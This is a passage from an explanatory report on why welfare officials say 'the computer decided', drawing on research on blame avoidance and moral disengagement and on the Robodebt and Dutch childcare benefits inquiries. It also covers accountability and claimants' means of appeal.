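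CK's right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, although the *SCHUFA* ruling extended this to scores that another organisation relies on heavily. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using the output of a high-risk AI system. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations, explains that the duty to explain falls on whoever used the output to decide, not on the company that built the system. A public agency therefore could not send the claimant to its software supplier for an answer.

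Claimants may have to wait to use this right. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte reports in *Digital Omnibus AI* that amendments EU governments adopted in June left that date unchanged. But another law firm, VdA, says the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply only from 2 December 2027.

Even then, someone refused by simple software could be covered by neither law. If the fridge case happened in an EU country, the AI Act probably would not cover the council's calculation. If a clerk had genuinely reviewed the refusal, it would not be a solely automated decision, so CK's right to an explanation would not apply either. The woman could still use her general right to see the data the council held about her, and might discover the refund that way if the council had recorded it separately from her wages.

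## Why officials point to the system

An official who truthfully blames the computer may still have a selfish reason for doing so. A Serbian social worker who could not correct the registry might have blamed it to protect herself, to end an upsetting conversation, or to show the claimant where to complain. We cannot infer her reason just from knowing what she was able to do.

There are at least five plausible explanations, and each leads to a different expectation about when officials will say that the computer decided.

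| Explanation | When officials should say it most | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blame | When a complaint could damage their career, even if they had a choice | They say it just as often when nobody could blame them |
| Displacing responsibility | When the system seems to have authority over them, in private as well as to claimants | They feel as responsible as officials who decide alone |
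| Moral buffer | When they handle cases through a screen and never meet the claimant | They say it just as often face to face |
| Coping | When they are busy, the claimant is upset and they have no help to offer | They say it just as often when they could solve the problem |
| Candour | When it is true | They say it about results they could have changed |

An official may have several of these reasons at once.

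### Protecting oneself

*The Blame Game* (2011), by the political scientist Christopher Hood, describes how politicians and officials try to escape blame. They may present events in a favourable light, hand risky duties to somebody else, or follow fixed procedures so that nobody can fault their judgement. An automated decision system helps with the last two. Polish employment counsellors had to justify changing the software's profile but not accepting it. If a change turned out badly, it was clearly the counsellor's doing. A cautious counsellor would therefore accept the profile and point to the software if anyone complained.

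If so, officials who worry about blame should welcome automation. For *Of rules and trust*, a master's thesis, Galdames (2023) interviewed staff at several levels of Chile's Institute of Social Services, which uses algorithms to decide who is eligible for pensions and other benefits. Officials who were more aware of having to answer for decisions favoured the algorithms, contrary to his hypothesis. He also found that staff had lost discretion, could not see how the algorithms worked and were unsure who had authority over them, and that this led to blame avoidance within the institute.

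These officials may have liked being able to blame the algorithms for decisions. Galdames suggests instead that strict evaluations and audits gave them a reason to trust the algorithms. Interviews at one institute cannot show which explanation is right. It would help to know how officials reacted if managers began to discipline them for the algorithms' mistakes, because those who wanted to avoid blame would presumably become less enthusiastic, while those who trusted the audits might not.

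### Feeling less responsible

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "displacement of responsibility" for a process in which people feel less responsible for causing harm because they see an authority as having dictated their actions. It is one form of moral disengagement, his name for the ways people switch off the self-criticism that would normally restrain them. Someone avoiding blame may know that their excuse is only an excuse, but displacement changes what people believe about their own conduct. A clerk who had displaced responsibility onto the software would say "it wasn't me" to a friend as well as to a claimant.

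*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) added the idea of a moral buffer, the distance that an automated interface puts between a person and the consequences of an action. The buffer is part of the equipment or procedure, and it makes Bandura's disengagement, which happens in the person's mind, easier. It can do this by keeping the affected person out of sight or by encouraging users to treat the computer as though it were making moral choices.

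Cummings gives the example of APACHE, a tool hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers intended it only for consultation, but overworked staff can start to follow a tool by default when it is usually right. Cummings imagines them explaining a decision to end life support by saying that "the computer did" it.

The evidence for the buffer is mostly indirect. Cummings cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people believed they were giving electric shocks to a stranger. About 70 per cent refused to go on when they could see the stranger, compared with 35 per cent when the stranger was somewhere else. Distance had a large effect, but the experiments did not involve a computer. Cummings also cites interviews with 29 computing students, who held computers at least partly responsible for errors. According to a later summary of this research by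 the economists Kirchkamp and Strobel, only 21 per cent held the computer morally responsible.

Physical distance also poorly explains what happened in Arkansas, where the nurses met the people whose care they were assessing and could see how disabled they were. At most, the laptop separated the nurses from the decision. The idea of a buffer fits helpline staff better, because they know a claimant only as a voice and a few screens of data.

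How much people rely on a computer can change, however. Cummings describes a flight simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who had to justify their strategies and results followed the automation blindly less often and performed better. They had to account for their choices whether or not they agreed with the computer. In Poland, only counsellors who disagreed with the computer had to justify their decisions, which probably encouraged them to follow it blindly.

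### Ending the conversation or taking the claimant's side

An official may also blame the computer just to cope with the workload. Suppose a helpline worker has a queue of callers and a man on the line who cannot pay his rent. She has no money to give him and cannot recalculate his award. Saying that the computer decided it lets him know that arguing with her is pointless, and may spare her another ten minutes of his distress. She can do this without fearing blame or feeling less responsible than she should. Lipsky described this kind of shortcut.

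The worker in this example is telling the truth when she points to the system, so it is hard to tell whether she does it to cope or to be candid. A better clue is whether she goes on to tell the man how to challenge the decision, provided she knows how.

Some officials go further and take the claimant's side. *Robot takeover?* (Ranerup and Henriksen, 2019) summarises a 2016 case study of Swedish national agencies in which Wihlborg, Larsson and Hedström suggested that officials could ally themselves with either the automated system or the citizen. The 2016 study shares its title and a researcher with an Örebro University project whose aims included examining how automation affects officials' ability to take responsibility.

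An official can say "the computer decided" to side with either the system or the claimant. Suppose a woman loses her benefit because the tax records show wages she never earned. One clerk tells her, "The computer decided, and it uses the official figures," meaning that she should trust the decision. Another tells her, "The computer decided, so get a letter from your employer and appeal," meaning that no person has looked at her case yet.

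A clerk's idea of the job may influence whether she sides with the system or the claimant. Ranerup and Henriksen cite a 2008 study of Belgian social services by Laurent, who found that computerisation suited a professional identity based on efficiency better than one based on closeness to clients. A clerk who values fast and consistent decisions might defend an output that a colleague would encourage the claimant to challenge. But the same clerk could probably do either in different cases, depending on whether she believed the claimant.

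Siding with a claimant is also risky because it means criticising one's employer. Officials might do it in person but not on a recorded call or in writing. An agency that studied only its own records could therefore overestimate its staff's loyalty to the system.

### What computers added to an old excuse

Officials blamed the rules long before they had computers. In *The Social Production of Indifference* (1992), the anthropologist Michael Herzfeld, who did much of his fieldwork in Greece, argued that both officials and clients blame "the system". An official can cite the law or a superior. A client who doesn't get what they came for can tell the neighbours that the bureaucracy is impossible, which is less embarrassing than admitting they handled the visit badly. People seldom challenge these excuses because they may need to use them one day.

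Officials had these motives before software, but software has made the excuse true more often. Lipsky's welfare workers had a choice when they cited the law, whereas a Universal Credit helpline clerk who blames the computer usually had no part in the calculation.

Software can also make the excuse harder to check. A claimant who doubted a clerk's reading of a rule could ask to see the rule and argue about its meaning, while an Arkansas claimant could have done little with a copy of the algorithm. But anyone with a calculator can check a published formula such as the universal credit taper, and mistakes there are easier to catch than mistakes in a clerk's private judgement about whether someone deserves help.

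### Sharing a decision with a computer

Some experiments have measured whether people feel less responsible when a computer is involved. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) describes one in which 399 people in Jena, Germany, mostly students, played a game for real money. A decider chose between a fair split, which gave everyone €10, and a selfish one, which gave the decider €12 and left another person with €2.

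Some deciders acted alone. Others shared the decision with a second person, and the selfish split went ahead only if both chose it. In a third version, a computer replaced the second person and made the selfish choice as often as people had in earlier sessions. The deciders knew this. Before learning the outcome, they rated their responsibility for it from 0 to 100.

People who shared the decision with another person felt 14 points less responsible than those who decided alone. Those who shared it with a computer felt, on average, about 2 points less responsible still, which puts them about 16 points below those who decided alone. The 2-point gap is small enough to be chance, and the journal version, by Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), accordingly reports no effect of the type of partner on perceived responsibility. Sharing with a computer therefore reduced people's sense of responsibility about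 as much as sharing with a person did.

Every decider in the game could still guarantee the fair split by choosing it, whatever the partner did. Their lower sense of responsibility therefore looks more like an excuse than an accurate judgement of what they could do. This supports Bandura's account over the explanation that officials are being candid when they point to the system.

Behaviour changed much less than feelings. Deciders who shared the decision with a computer chose the selfish split slightly more often than those who acted alone, and those who shared it with a person chose it slightly more often still, but neither difference was statistically significant. Kirchkamp and Strobel contrast this with a smaller experiment by Dana and colleagues, in which 26 per cent of people were selfish when deciding alone and 65 per cent when two had to agree. Guilt did not differ significantly in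 the Jena study either. The study had about 60 deciders in each version, so it could have missed a modest effect. Its findings also seem somewhat unsettled, because an earlier conference version by Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment on how much choice people need to feel responsible. The 274 online participants watched videos of a delivery drone that got into trouble ten times. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and a simulated AI system greyed out any it classed as unsafe. This left some participants with six options and others with four, two or one. Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in less than 2 per cent of decisions. In the last round, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

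Participants who had only one option felt less responsible than everyone else. Those with two options and those with six did not differ significantly, so even a small choice was enough to keep people feeling responsible. The single-option group also felt they understood less and had contributed less to the crash. They rated the developer no more responsible than the others did, so they had not simply shifted their responsibility to the developer.

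The single option resembles the job of the Dutch grants officers in the early 1980s, who could only accept or reject the computer's result. If the drone findings apply to these officers, one who said "it's not really my decision" would be sincere and fairly accurate.

In Jena, people felt less responsible even though they kept full control, while in the drone study a choice between two actions was enough to prevent the drop. Both effects may be real despite the apparent conflict, because every participant in the drone study worked with an AI system, and the researchers could not tell whether its presence had already lowered everyone's ratings. Working with a computer might reduce a person's sense of responsibility, and losing the last real choice might reduce it further.

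### Delegating to machines and taking their advice

People are also less honest when they can give a machine a vague instruction. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Among those who had to let a machine report for them, about 75 per cent were honest if they wrote explicit rules, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6", about half if they chose example data to train the machine on, and about 15 per cent if they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

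The dial let people cheat without spelling out the lie, and this mattered more than whether the agent was a machine. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, there was no evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from other people. In a second task, involving tax, they told machines to declare an average of 82.9 per cent of their income and told people to declare 85 per cent.

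Frontline officials rarely choose a system's settings, so these results apply more to ministers and managers. A manager can ask for a system that "reduces overpayments" without saying which claimants should lose money. The Polish ministry came close to this when it adjusted its scoring to put a fixed share of the unemployed in each profile.

Frontline officials are more like the people Köbis and colleagues recruited to carry out the instructions. These people obeyed only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. An official who cannot refuse to apply an output might still refuse to defend it, and saying "the computer decided" is one way to do that.

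Other experiments have tested whether people follow advice because it comes from a computer. In the first, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Those who were told it came from an algorithm did not follow it more readily. In a second experiment, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and again the source of the prediction made no clear difference. A later experiment with civil servants did not find this bias.

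These results are hard to reconcile with an older study described by Cummings, in which 39 of 40 people followed wrong instructions from a computer although they could have checked them. The difference may be that these people were monitoring gauges while doing a tracking task and had to look for the contrary evidence, whereas the people judging teachers had it in front of them. A benefits clerk with four minutes per case is probably more like the people monitoring gauges.

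The bias against minority teachers suggests a less sympathetic reason for pointing to a system. An official who distrusts a claimant may accept, without checking, an unfavourable output that they would have questioned for somebody else, and then truthfully say that it came from the computer. A claimant could not detect this from one conversation, and an auditor would need to compare how often staff checked similar outputs for different groups.

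### Why a benefits desk is different

In these experiments, researchers asked participants privately how responsible they felt, or watched what they chose. None of the experiments recorded what people say to someone who has just lost money. A clerk may feel entirely responsible and still blame the computer because a caller is shouting, or feel no responsibility and say "I'm sorry, let me look into it" because her manager listens to the calls.

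The clerk also has a job to lose, and she sees many similar cases each week. Someone who feels guilty about the first refusal may feel very little by the two-hundredth, and a half-hour experiment cannot show that change. Participants in experiments also usually know what they are allowed to do, whereas some Serbian social workers did not know whether they could override a notification. Galdames makes a related criticism of research on attitudes to algorithms, much of which asks people to choose between an algorithm and a human, a choice officials seldom get.

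For a more realistic test, an agency could give half of its helpline staff, chosen at random, the power to pause a deduction while a colleague checked it. If staff blamed the computer mainly because they had no help to offer, those with the new power should blame it less often. If they were protecting themselves, they might go on blaming it and leave the power unused, since pausing a deduction would put their own name on the case. The agency would also need to record whether staff told callers how to appeal, and to ask staff in confidence how responsible they felt.

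## What happens to accountability

Whatever an official's reason for blaming the computer, the claimant may end up with nobody to hold to account. Bovens, the Dutch scholar who traced the automation of the student grants office with Zouridis, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

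The actor can be one person or a whole agency. The forum is whoever the actor has to answer to, such as a manager, a court or a parliament. Bovens (2005), in *Public Accountability*, also allowed for forums that nobody can meet, such as the general public or, for devout Christians, God. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* notes that consequences can be positive, so an official who explains a decision well may benefit from having to explain it.

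### Where "the system decided" breaks the chain

Suppose a man asks at a benefits office why his housing payment has fallen by £80 a month.

| Part of the relationship | If the clerk made the decision | If she says "the system decided" |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The clerk, on behalf of her agency | He hears of a machine, not of anyone who could answer to him |
| Forum | The man, then her manager or a tribunal | He is still at the desk but does not know whom to ask |
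| Duty to explain | She gives her reasons | She has no reasons of her own to give |
| Questions | He objects that his rent has not changed | Nobody in the room can respond |
| Judgement | Her manager decides whether she made a mistake | Nobody looks for a mistake |
| Consequences | He gets the £80 back, and she may get a warning | The same deduction comes off next month |

Accountability first fails when the official names the computer as the decision-maker, and the other failures follow from that. A computer has no duty to explain a decision and nothing to lose from it. Once the man accepts that the computer made the decision, he has little reason to ask anyone to justify it.

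He never had much power to hold the clerk to account, though. He cannot discipline her or restore his own £80, even if she made the decision herself. He depends on a manager, a tribunal or an ombudsman, so the phrase does most damage when it stops him from going to one of them. If the clerk said the department made the decision, there would again be someone to hold accountable, provided the department has someone who can explain and change what the software did.

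### Why nobody further up answers

Often nobody in the department can answer for the decision, or several people each point to another. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what that person did, knew and could have prevented. He thought blaming whoever is at the top may punish someone who knew nothing about it, while blaming everybody lets the people who did most of the harm off lightly.

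In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were making the problem worse. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Nissenbaum, summarise the four barriers to accountability in that argument:

- **Many hands.** Software adds designers, programmers and suppliers to the officials who already share a decision.
- **Bugs.** Developers can shrug off a mistake by treating software errors as unavoidable.
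- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the computer as though it were a moral actor.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies keep the rights to their software while denying responsibility for what it does.

"Computer says no" is the plainest example of the scapegoat barrier, in which blaming a computer obscures who is responsible. The excuse usually matters least when a clerk uses it, because clerks seldom control the software. But a minister who blames "the system" for a wrong decision may be hiding their own choice.

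In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies described how an organisation can hand its decisions to a complicated rule book or set of procedures, so that nobody can find the source of a mistake. He called this an accountability sink, according to Progressive Geographies' *Dan Davies, The Unaccountability Machine* (2024).

One of Davies's examples does not involve a computer. In April 1999 a KLM flight from Beijing brought 440 ground squirrels to Schiphol Airport in Amsterdam without the right import papers. The essay *Accountability sinks* recounts that the airport could not send them on to the customer in Athens, and nobody could correct the error and send them back. Staff put all 440 into an industrial shredder on the orders of the Dutch agriculture ministry, whose officials were not at the airport to see the order carried out.

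Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes Davies as saying that for an accountability sink to work, "it has to break a link". The people affected by a decision must have no way to influence how the system operates. A practical test is therefore whether a complaint can reach anyone able to change the outcome, which it can't if a helpline records complaints and forwards them to nobody.

Many hands and accountability sinks can occur separately. A single manager might create an accountability sink by writing a bad rule and then making sure never to hear about it. A dozen people might share a decision and still correct it promptly when somebody complains. Two national inquiries in which investigators could read the emails show how well these explanations fit the evidence.

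### Robodebt

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services (later Services Australia), which ran the benefits service Centrelink, compared the earnings people had declared with the figures their employers had given the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, software divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and calculated a debt.

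Suppose a woman has no work for the first half of a year and claims benefit, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the second half. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year without giving exact dates. Averaging spreads this over 26 fortnights and gives A$1,000 for each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The department concludes that it overpaid her, although she declared her income correctly. By law, her entitlement depended on what she actually earned in each fortnight.

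The Department of Human Services had good reason to know that averaging was unreliable. In a 2014 analysis, before the scheme began, just over 95 per cent of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts it calculated manually, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's published summary of the Royal Commission's report.

### What staff were to tell people

Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. They contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, the employer. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notifications a week and wanted people to deal with them online. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the Royal Commission's overview, describes a deliberate decision to leave the compliance division's phone number off the letters. The department also told compliance officers to direct people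 online, and its debt notices did not explain how it had calculated the debts.

Centrelink staff had instructions not to intervene. The New Daily's *Centrelink debt system a ‘success’* (2017) reports that an internal memo obtained by the broadcaster ABC told them to refer customers online and not to process the reviews themselves. The memo added in bold, "Do not cancel the activity under any circumstances". The New Daily's *Centrelink officers told to chase debts they know are wrong* (2017) reports on an anonymous letter in which a compliance officer alleged that staff could correct a wrong debt only if the customer identified the mistake, even when staff had evidence of it. Centrelink denied the letter's claims.

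Luke Baker reviewed disputed decisions for Centrelink between 2014 and 2017. The debt team had previously sent an explanation of each debt, but under Robodebt these explanations were missing. InDaily's *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission* (2023) reported Baker's evidence that the reasoning behind the debts seemed "bizarre or magical", and that staff had no training in reviewing them. Employees who raised concerns were told "over and over" that the system was working as intended, according to Bannister, in *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*.

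So the department gave its staff somewhere to refer people but very little information to pass on to them. An official in Baker's position who said "the system raised it and I can't see why" would have been telling the truth. But this evidence does not show how often staff blamed the computer, and the commission did not assume that its staff witnesses were typical.

Staff also tried to warn their superiors. Compliance officer Colleen Taylor emailed the department's secretary, its most senior official, in February 2017. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) adds that some anonymous public servants felt silenced when they spoke up, and some left the public service.

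Another compliance officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, is now suing the Commonwealth. She alleges that when she objected to averaging in 2016, her team leader told her she could carry on, ask for a transfer or find a job outside the public service. *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026) reports that the Commonwealth denies receiving her concerns about whether the scheme was lawful. If her account is right, her complaint, like those of claimants, reached no one who would take responsibility for the scheme.

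### Whom the inquiries held responsible

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 after taking evidence from 115 witnesses and receiving more than 958,000 documents. According to the report's introduction, direct evidence of what happened was so scarce that the commission had to quote emails and briefs at length.

Those documents showed that in 2014 and early 2015, lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law, had warned that averaging might not be consistent with it. The Department of Human Services then removed the word "averaging" from the proposal that went to Cabinet, and the proposal instead promised no change in how officials would assess income. The commission concluded that Mark Withnell, a senior manager, had set out to mislead Cabinet, but it could not conclude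 that two less senior officials involved in the rewording had meant to do so.

The released summary also describes failures by senior people once the scheme was running. Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services from 2011 to 2017, "did nothing of substance" when she learned of information showing that averaging was illegal. The department's chief lawyer had no reasonable basis for assuring Campbell's successor, Renée Leon, that the legal position was strong. Michael Keenan failed in his responsibility as minister to satisfy himself that the department was acting lawfully.

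The commission also criticised Scott Morrison, who approved the proposal as social services minister in 2015 and later became prime minister. It rejected as "untrue" his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice, the Goulburn Post reported. In a sealed chapter, the commission referred Morrison, Campbell, Withnell and three other officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

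NACC (2026) published its findings on 11 March. It found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015. It made the same finding against Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of that department, for intentionally misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corrupt conduct. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Some of the key admissions made to its investigators cannot be used in a criminal trial.

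In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) said the investigation had cleared him of misleading Cabinet and showed that his evidence about averaging was not untrue. Canberra Daily's *Secret robodebt scandal report made public* (2026) reported that the NACC attributed his failure to realise the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. But the NACC was examining a few specific events for corrupt conduct, and a minister can be accountable for a bad scheme without being corrupt. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that ministers of the former government bear "ultimate responsibility".

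A separate public service inquiry found in September 2024 that 12 people had breached the code of conduct 97 times, according to APSC's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce*. Campbell committed 12 of the breaches and Leon 13, SBS reported. ACOSS, the national welfare council, noted that the commissioner could not sanction either of them because both had left the public service. During the inquiry, several former agency heads had disputed whether it could investigate them, and parliament had to amend the law to make clear that it could.

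Robodebt therefore met nearly every part of Bovens's definition of accountability, but slowly. Several forums questioned and judged the people involved, but the consequences for individuals were slight. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, lost A$11,500 from her bank account in 2017 even though she had agreed to a payment plan. In 2026 she told a reporter that Australians should not be surprised "that no one's going to get in trouble".

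### How well the three accounts explain Robodebt

The problem of many hands was real but could be solved. In August 2018, for example, outside lawyers sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The official who had ordered the advice said she had told two colleagues about it. Both denied this, and the commission believed them. The department's lawyers had left it to her to decide what to do with the draft, and nobody acted on it. More than a year later the government was still raising debts by averaging. Holmes could work out who had failed to act, much as Thompson recommended, but only through a royal commission.

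Of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability, the computer as scapegoat is the most relevant here. Even the nickname "Robodebt" suggests a malfunctioning robot, yet in 2015 the department ran a manual version that also relied on the tax office's figures to raise debts against people who did not respond. The software had faults, such as counting some earnings twice, but the department intended the averaging, so the scheme would still have produced unlawful debts if every bug had been fixed.

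Davies's test shows most clearly that a complaint could reach someone able to cancel one debt but had no effect on how the system calculated everyone else's. By 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had set aside debts because averaging could not prove that a person owed anything. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but otherwise ignored its reasoning.

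The department's approach to the courts had a similar effect. When a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in February 2019, the department recalculated it within days. It later sought to reduce the debt to zero using other evidence, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, sued that June. The government settled in November 2019, and the Federal Court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt, a result that thousands of complaints had not achieved.

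### The Dutch inquiries

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal raises the same questions, though software played a smaller part in it. During the 2010s the tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay large sums. Parents who could not prove they had paid a small share of the childcare costs might have to return the whole year's benefit. A risk model selected some applications for checking, and according to Amnesty International, the officials who checked them were not told why. But officials themselves demanded the money back, and they believed the law gave them no choice.

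Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, agreed with officials that the law required full repayment. It then reversed its position and held that the tax office could consider whether full repayment was proportionate, so the requirement officials had cited was only one interpretation of the law.

A parliamentary committee looked more broadly at Dutch public services in *Klem tussen balie en beleid* ("Stuck between counter and policy", 2021), examining the tax office, the employee insurance agency and the driving test authority. It found that politicians and ministries made rules with too little thought about whether agencies could carry them out, and that frontline staff had too little room to help people whose cases did not fit. Much like the staff at Schiphol, an official could see a rule produce an absurd result but could neither depart from it nor get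 it changed.

A later parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), assigned responsibility much more widely. It concluded that parliament, the government and the courts had all failed to protect people, and warned that a similar scandal could happen again.

The conclusion is probably fair, since parliament passed the harsh laws, the tax office applied them harshly and the judges allowed it. But it illustrates Thompson's worry about blaming everybody. The whole cabinet had resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and its prime minister, Mark Rutte, went on to lead the next cabinet. A collective resignation is a consequence of a sort, but it does not distinguish the people who ignored warnings from those who never received any.

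In both countries, frontline officials could truthfully say that the decision was made elsewhere. Australia's investigators traced it to particular people who had concealed a legal problem. The Dutch inquiries found less concealment and more institutions relying on each other to notice the harm. Fixing one of these problems would not necessarily fix the other.

### The case that automation improves accountability

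Officials were not necessarily more accountable before they had computers. Boston's housing staff could favour elderly white applicants because nobody saw them searching for the right files. A Dutch grants officer who decided that women could sew their own clothes probably did not record this as a reason. Thousands of small decisions like these are almost impossible to supervise. But a coded rule applies to everyone in the same way, so an inspector can check it for every claimant by reading it once.

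Even Robodebt supports this argument. Because the scheme used one method for everybody, one court declaration was enough to discredit it. The government could then identify the people affected. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 of them and wrote off another A$1.751 billion in debts. If 500 officials had each made up unfair debts in their own way, no court could have dealt with them all at once, and many people would never have learned that their debts were unfair. The refunds did not undo the harm. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme.

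Applying coded rules uniformly also let Robodebt raise unlawful debts on a scale that no group of officials could have managed. Whether such rules make an agency more accountable therefore depends on how soon someone finds a mistake and whether that person can act on it.

**Somebody independent has to compare the rules with the law.** The Ombudsman inspected Robodebt's business rules in 2017 and concluded that they accurately captured the legal requirements. The Department of Social Services had supplied weak legal advice supporting averaging, and Wilson had misled the investigation. Ministers then cited the report for two years as proof that the scheme was lawful. A mistaken inspection can be worse than none, because the agency can cite it in reply to every later complaint. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended making business rules and algorithms available to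 independent experts, and giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. Either measure would make it harder for an agency to control what the inspector sees.

**The inspector has to check results as well as code.** Anyone who had compared averaged debts with a sample of payslips would have found the fault without reading the code. Inspecting only the code also misses what officials type into the system, as in Ontario and Poland, where staff steered results through their answers. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) points out that systems built on past decisions can reproduce the biases of the people who made them, so for statistical scores an inspector would have to examine the data too.

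**A mistake in one case has to prompt a search for others.** The main advantage of a uniform rule is that one error can reveal others, but the Australian department lost this advantage by treating each tribunal defeat as an isolated case. The commission recommended publishing significant tribunal decisions and setting up a system to bring them to senior officials' attention. It also wanted better ways for frontline staff to report problems. Someone like Baker, who sees one inexplicable debt after another, may notice a faulty rule months before an auditor does.

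Somebody needs both the authority to stop the system and a reason to use it. Campbell had the authority to seek proper legal advice but did not use it. An agency could name one senior official who must respond in writing to evidence of a fault and pause the software if there is no good answer. That would also reduce the problem of many hands, because later investigators would know where to start. The official should not be able to avoid discipline by resigning, which is why the commission wanted disciplinary powers to extend to former agency heads.

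None of this would have helped the woman with averaged earnings unless she could also get her own debt corrected during the inspection. An audit might take a year, and she would need money for food in the meantime.

The Australian government accepted 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle. When the commission reported in July 2023, the software behind the Targeted Compliance Framework was already cancelling people's payments unlawfully.

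## What happens to the claimant's means of challenge

A claimant who has lost a payment cannot wait for an inquiry to work out who was responsible. She needs a practical way to get the decision explained, reviewed and corrected. Hearing that "the computer decided" can discourage her from challenging the decision, even if the statement is true and she has the right to appeal.

### How a challenge fails

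A successful challenge takes several steps, and an official who blames the computer can obstruct each of them:

1. The claimant has to know that she can challenge the decision. If a clerk says "there's nothing I can do", she may conclude that nobody else can help either.
2. She needs something to dispute, and she does not get it from hearing only that the computer decided.
3. A reviewer has to consider the case afresh. One who looks at the same screen as the clerk will probably reach the same result.
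4. She has to keep going until the reviewer decides. Every fruitless call costs her time and makes giving up look more sensible.

A claimant who gives up leaves little trace, because agencies count appeals and not the people who decided against making one.

Child Poverty Action Group's two *Computer says "No!"* reports of 2019 found problems with the early steps in universal credit. The first covered poor explanations, and the second described officials wrongly telling claimants that they could not challenge a decision and staff failing to treat requests in the online journal as requests for reconsideration. The payment statements have since improved, but officials' typed decisions still left out appeal rights in 2023, so some claimants who spotted a mistake may not have known that they could challenge it.

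Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan, had a clear ground for appeal but still needed months to win. NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, a KFF Health News investigation published in July 2026, reports that Noon, who has a rare inflammatory disease, applied in August 2025 for Medicaid under Freedom to Work, a programme for disabled people with jobs. The state notified her that she was not disabled and earned too much. Her lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, thinks the software failed to register her disability, although the state already had the information, and so used the wrong income formula. Medicaid is supposed to count only half of some disabled people's earnings.

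Noon said that when she phoned for help, state workers "didn't know anything about" the programme. She paid hundreds of dollars for her medicines while she appealed, and often wanted to give up. The state approved her in January.

Michigan's health department says it knows of no widespread problem with how the system handles disability. Deloitte, which runs the system, says it found no anomalies that routinely deny disabled people Medicaid. Kolosova's organisation hears of two or three Freedom to Work denials a month. That is too few to prove a general fault, but the figure includes only people who phoned a disability rights group.

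### What a fair hearing requires

The US Supreme Court set the classic standard in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York had been stopping people's welfare payments before offering them a full hearing. The Court required a hearing first, because someone who is eligible but cut off may have nothing to live on while they argue their case. The agency had to give its reasons in advance. The claimant could then present evidence, question opposing witnesses and bring a lawyer, though the state did not have to provide one. An impartial person had to decide based on the rules and the evidence at the hearing, and explain the decision.

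Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. It weighed three things: how much the claimant stood to lose, how likely a mistake was and how far extra safeguards would prevent it, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government.

Both rulings came before software made many of these decisions. A claimant can ask a caseworker how she knows that a man is living in the house, but can't question a formula in the same way. In "Technological Due Process" (2008), the American legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that automated decisions needed new safeguards. She gave the example of Colorado, where coders had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the public benefits system. Citron wanted systems to record the facts and rules behind each decision. She also wanted hearing officers to be trained on people's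 tendency to trust computers, and to explain in detail whenever they relied on a computer's result.

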